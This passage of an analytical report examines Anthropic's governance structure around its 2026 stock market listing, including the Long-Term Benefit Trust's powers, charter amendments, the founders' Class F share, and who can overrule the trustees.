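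His reading may be more plausible than he thought. Delaware law already gives a class of stock a separate vote on amendments that would harm its rights, and the Trust holds all of Class T. The Article IX votes could then be required in addition to the Trust's consent. He had also worried that Anthropic might leave the Class T provisions alone and rewrite the separate article on how the board is elected, but the clause in Article IV seemed to cover that case.

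loops reached a similar view of the September 2026 certificate, finding nothing in it that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting Class T into ordinary common stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority. On this reading, any power to overrule the trustees had to come from the Trust Agreement, which is also where Stein-Perlman had expected to find it.

A charter amendment needs approval from directors whom the Trust may have elected, while a contract could let stockholders act without them. Even strong charter protections would be much less effective if stockholders could replace the trustees under a private agreement.

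Some readers doubted that the documents would matter much in a crisis. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that Amazon and Google would hardly have invested billions if they thought Anthropic might stop developing AI for months or years. Another replied that investors often accept a small chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough. Stein-Perlman pointed to OpenAI, whose board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors. Even a Trust with strong voting rights could face the same pressure.

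### The case for a stockholder failsafe

Anthropic presented the supermajority rule as a precaution against its own mistakes. It called the Trust an experiment and said that such structures are rarely right on the first try. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but wanted a way to make changes without their agreement if they refused to fix something that was plainly not working. The required percentages would rise over time because the company would have learned more and the stakes would be higher.

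Its lawyers put more weight on protecting stockholders. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they describe two ways to make major changes to the Trust besides a supermajority vote. The trustees could agree on the changes with the stockholders or, until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. That limit makes sense because after that point the trustees would be negotiating with directors they had largely chosen themselves.

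Anthropic chose the first trustees, but the trustees elect their own successors after consulting the company, and no outside group votes on them. Without the failsafe, nobody could overrule the trustees, and the Trust would be hard to repair if they became reckless or stopped doing their job.

The Trust was meant to check the decisions of the founders, who run the company, and the investors, who want a return, but these same people decide whether it has failed. Because their votes are counted separately, both groups have to agree. This protects the Trust when they disagree, but much less when both want to release a profitable model and only the trustees object.

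### The 61% clause

Drake Thomas, who bought the March 2025 certificate, objected to the 61% clause, which could leave the Trust's three directors on a five-member board one vote short on some decisions. The Trust's later four seats out of seven, or 57%, would also have been too few.

Thomas moderately lowered his estimate of the Trust's power as a result. That seems about right, because the clause's importance depended on a list he had not seen. loops found that the clause was no longer in the September 2026 certificate, but thought the private Investors' Rights Agreement probably still gave the Electing Preferred Director some powers.

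Thomas worried more about whether the trustees knew enough about AI safety and paid enough attention. Two of the first five had been chosen partly for expertise in that area or in national security, and both left early. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that two more of the original trustees had finished their terms. The only one of the five left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization.

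By late October 2026 the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). None of the four had made a career in AI safety research. The fifth place had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move broke no rule that Anthropic had made public, but it is awkward for a body meant to be independent of the company.

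## The 2026 amendments and the stock market listing

### Series H and the September certificate

Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion in a Series H round at a $965 billion valuation. This was the last lettered series before the listing, and it raised more than Series A to G combined (about $53 billion by Forge's figures). If Series H carried the same 1x preference as the earlier series, preferred holders now had first claim to about $118 billion in a sale.

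Anthropic amended its charter again in September, while preparing to list on the stock market. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates one of the changes, a 1-for-1,000 reverse split of the Class T stock, to 17 September. The split turned the Trust's 1,000 shares into one, but the Trust lost nothing because it still held the whole class.

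The September certificate also dropped the 61% clause, and this change reduced the Electing Preferred Director's influence. According to loops, this director had only one special power left in the charter. The board could issue authorized stock by a simple majority, but issuing some stock, such as shares for a new employee option plan, would trigger anti-dilution terms unless this director approved. These terms normally let preferred stock convert into more common shares, which makes the new stock more expensive for everyone else.

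loops found no way in this certificate for stockholders to override the Trust, but noticed a possible limit on it elsewhere. The wording implied that the Trust was a party to the private Voting Agreement, which might have committed it to electing certain directors. loops also expected Anthropic to replace the certificate just before the listing with a more interesting one that gave the founders special votes, and Anthropic did so about two months later.

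### What happened to the preferred stock

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The public bought 1.127 billion shares of Class A, the ordinary voting common stock, and nearly all of them were new. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised.

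Anthropic's preferred stock almost certainly became common stock at the same time. The NVCA model charter converts all preferred stock automatically when a company completes a large enough public offering, since few public investors would want to rank behind earlier buyers. Anthropic's registration statement describes five classes of common stock for the listed company, and the rights it gives them leave no room for a separate vote by preferred stockholders.

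Conversion would have ended the liquidation preferences, the 6% dividend and the preferred holders' right to choose a director. Investors would have given up little of value, because at a $1.5 trillion valuation even the Series H buyers, who had paid the most, were better off with common stock than with a right to their money back.

The new classes preserved the old division between voting and non-voting investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A and Class N as identical except in voting and conversion. Class A has one vote per share, while Class N has none except where the law requires it. Holders of voting preferred stock presumably received Class A, and the strategic partners received Class N.

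*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, reports the largest outside stakes from the final prospectus. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google owned 13.4%, and none of these shares carried general votes. Amazon's stake is above the 12% cap that Rijo had reported, so the cap may apply to only some of its shares or be calculated differently. Part of Amazon's stake came from notes that converted into stock when Anthropic went public.

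A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could therefore sell its shares to ordinary investors without discounting them for the missing vote, but it could not gain votes by keeping them.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners together bought another $26 billion of Class N at the offering price. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward financing they had already promised, so Anthropic got that cash sooner but could ask them for that much less later.

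According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund received another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. Those shares carry no general vote either.

### Comparing earlier prices with $83

Anthropic split its stock between the Series G round and the offering, so each old share became several new ones. Series G investors therefore had not lost money, even though the Series G price of $259.14 was about three times the offering price.

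Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven co-founders owned about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. That is more than the 1.47 billion or so shares that the Series G price and valuation imply the whole company had in February.

The split was probably ten for one. If the fund's 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, there were about 17 billion shares in October. A ten-for-one split would have turned February's 1.47 billion into 14.7 billion, and Series H, converted notes and the fund's own shares could account for the rest. A five-for-one split would have left only 7.3 billion, and a fifteen-for-one split would have produced 22 billion. The table assumes ten for one:

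| Shares | Original issue price | Price after the split | Offering price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $2.57 | $0.26 | about 320 times |
| Series B and C | $11.23 | $1.12 | 74 times |
| D-1 | $30.00 | $3.00 | 28 times |
| E-1 | $56.09 | $5.61 | 15 times |
| F-1 | $140.97 | $14.10 | 5.9 times |
| G-1 | $259.14 | $25.91 | 3.2 times |
| E-2, F-2 and G-3 | $20.93 | $2.09 | 40 times |

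The last row again shows the value of fixing the conversion price in advance. A G-3 holder made 40 times the original price, while a G-1 holder in the same round made about three times.

### The founders' Class F share

The founders did not own enough stock to control a listed company by ordinary votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. Anthropic solved this with Class F, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

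The share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, whose first members are the seven co-founders. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, names them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the share.

Anthropic had said it would issue the Class F share immediately before completing the offering, which closed on 20 November. Zinner, who used the final prospectus, also describes the share as part of the new charter. The founders' control therefore took effect much as proposed.

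If holders of 90% of the Class A votes supported a stockholder proposal and the Founder LLC opposed it, the proposal would get 44.9% of the total vote and fail. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, and Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote stock held by charities.

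Public stockholders matter more when there is no majority among the founders, because the Class F votes then follow the split among Class A holders. In the same example, the proposal would pass with 90%. If every founder takes a side on a yes-or-no question, a tie is possible with six founders but not with seven.

The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing this control. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away up to 98% and still have a say in the Class F vote. Without this arrangement, large donations would gradually have reduced the founders' control of the company.

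### How Class F and Class T divide control

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote in total | yes |
| N | mainly strategic partners | none, except where the law requires | same as Class A |
| F | the Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | none |
| T | the Trust | elects and removes a majority of directors | none |
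| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters | none |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can choose all three. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which drew on a draft of the filing, listed the three directors as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one person still to be named. The preferred stockholders' old seat passed to a vote the founders control.

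The Trust elects the other four directors. According to Zinner, it gained the right to four seats in February 2026, and one of the four requires an additional approval. If the founders can withhold that approval, the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats, less than a majority.

The founders and the Trust can each block many major changes. The board must propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, so directors elected by the Trust can block one if they hold a majority of the board. Class F alone has enough votes to approve or reject the amendment in the stockholder vote. A sale of the whole company normally needs both board and stockholder approval too.

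According to the registration statement, the Trust still has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it has to act mainly by electing directors and giving advice. The chief executive, whom the Trust might want to restrain, helps control the other board seats.

### Who can overrule the Trust

In October 2026, Anthropic published the Trust Agreement and the founder agreement as exhibits to its registration statement. Stein-Perlman had asked for the Trust Agreement more than two years earlier. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits also includes the Investors' Rights Agreement but not the Voting Agreement, which loops wanted Anthropic to publish.

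Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That would be a considerable change, because before the listing the charter's separate count required support from the founders, Series A and the other voting preferred stock. Series A and the other voting preferred stock disappeared as groups when preferred stock became common.

Employees appear to take part in this through Class E, a stock Anthropic created for staff other than the co-founders. It carries no economic rights, and its holders can vote only on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections, which fits Mowshowitz's reading. According to Rijo, an employee who goes to work for a rival loses the stock.

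On this reading, investors who want faster releases can no longer help overrule the Trust unless they persuade people inside the company. That removes the danger Stein-Perlman originally feared, that a few large investors would vote the trustees out of power. But it increases the danger that the people who run Anthropic, whom the Trust is supposed to check, could overrule it, because they hire, pay and promote the employees whose votes they would need.

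Employees often own stock too, and could lose money if the Trust delayed a profitable model. But they know more than investors about what the company is building, and some would presumably side with trustees who raised a serious safety concern. Requiring a large majority of employees to agree would give those people a real chance to block the founders, whereas management would find it much easier to win a bare majority.

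OpenAI's employees helped bring back Sam Altman in 2023 even though they had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees could apply the same pressure and, if Mowshowitz is right, also cast votes that count.

The founders have less formal influence over who becomes a trustee. The trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, but Zinner describes this only as advance notice. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so at least one founder would hear about a candidate before the appointment.

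She can do so as a manager because Nasdaq does not require a "controlled company" to have a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### What happens as founders leave

Class F keeps its full 50.1% of the general vote as founders leave. A majority of those who remain in the Founder LLC directs that share, so if only three were left, two of them could control the general vote. The share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the original seven remaining.

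Class A holders would then have all the general votes and could choose the three directors the founders used to elect. They still couldn't elect a majority of the board, because Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point.

KSL reports that when Class F ends, the board would also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so about a third of the directors would face election each year. Even without a trust, this would slow a hostile buyer, who would normally need two annual elections to replace most of the board. Large US companies have mostly abandoned such boards and elect every director each year, which makes directors more responsive to stockholders.

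Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the Trust would lose its Class T stock. If someone with no commitment to the company's mission acquired it, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This is fairly weak protection, because the new holder could elect directors who weighed public benefit against profit differently.

### Reactions to the new structure

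Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that its plans for later changes preserve flexibility if circumstances change. It also warned investors that this structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, even over the long term. But Mowshowitz thought the filing as a whole played down how much Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

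Supporters of founder control can point to its growing use and to stock returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of US companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

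These returns are not strong evidence that founder control improves performance. Founders can most easily demand extra votes when investors badly want their stock, so companies with such structures may have been better to begin with. In addition, Ritter's comparison covers financial returns, while Anthropic's main argument for its structure concerns the public.

Control by seven people has some advantages over control by one. The Jerusalem Post contrasts the plan with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. While all seven founders remain, Dario Amodei can't direct Class F without the support of at least three others. But the founders have worked together closely for years, left OpenAI as a group and run the company together, so they may be less likely than outsiders to challenge one another.

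The founders' votes also protect them from investors who want more caution, as well as from those who want more profit. The Jerusalem Post mentions that Meta resisted stockholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Anthropic's public stockholders could raise similar concerns about its models, but they could not pass a proposal that most of the founders opposed.

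A challenge on safety grounds would therefore have to come mainly from the Trust. Mowshowitz doubts it has the right people for this, and calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' experience in public policy, national security and running large organizations could help them spot mismanagement or a conflict of interest. It would help less in judging whether a model was too dangerous to release, unless they could get independent technical advice.
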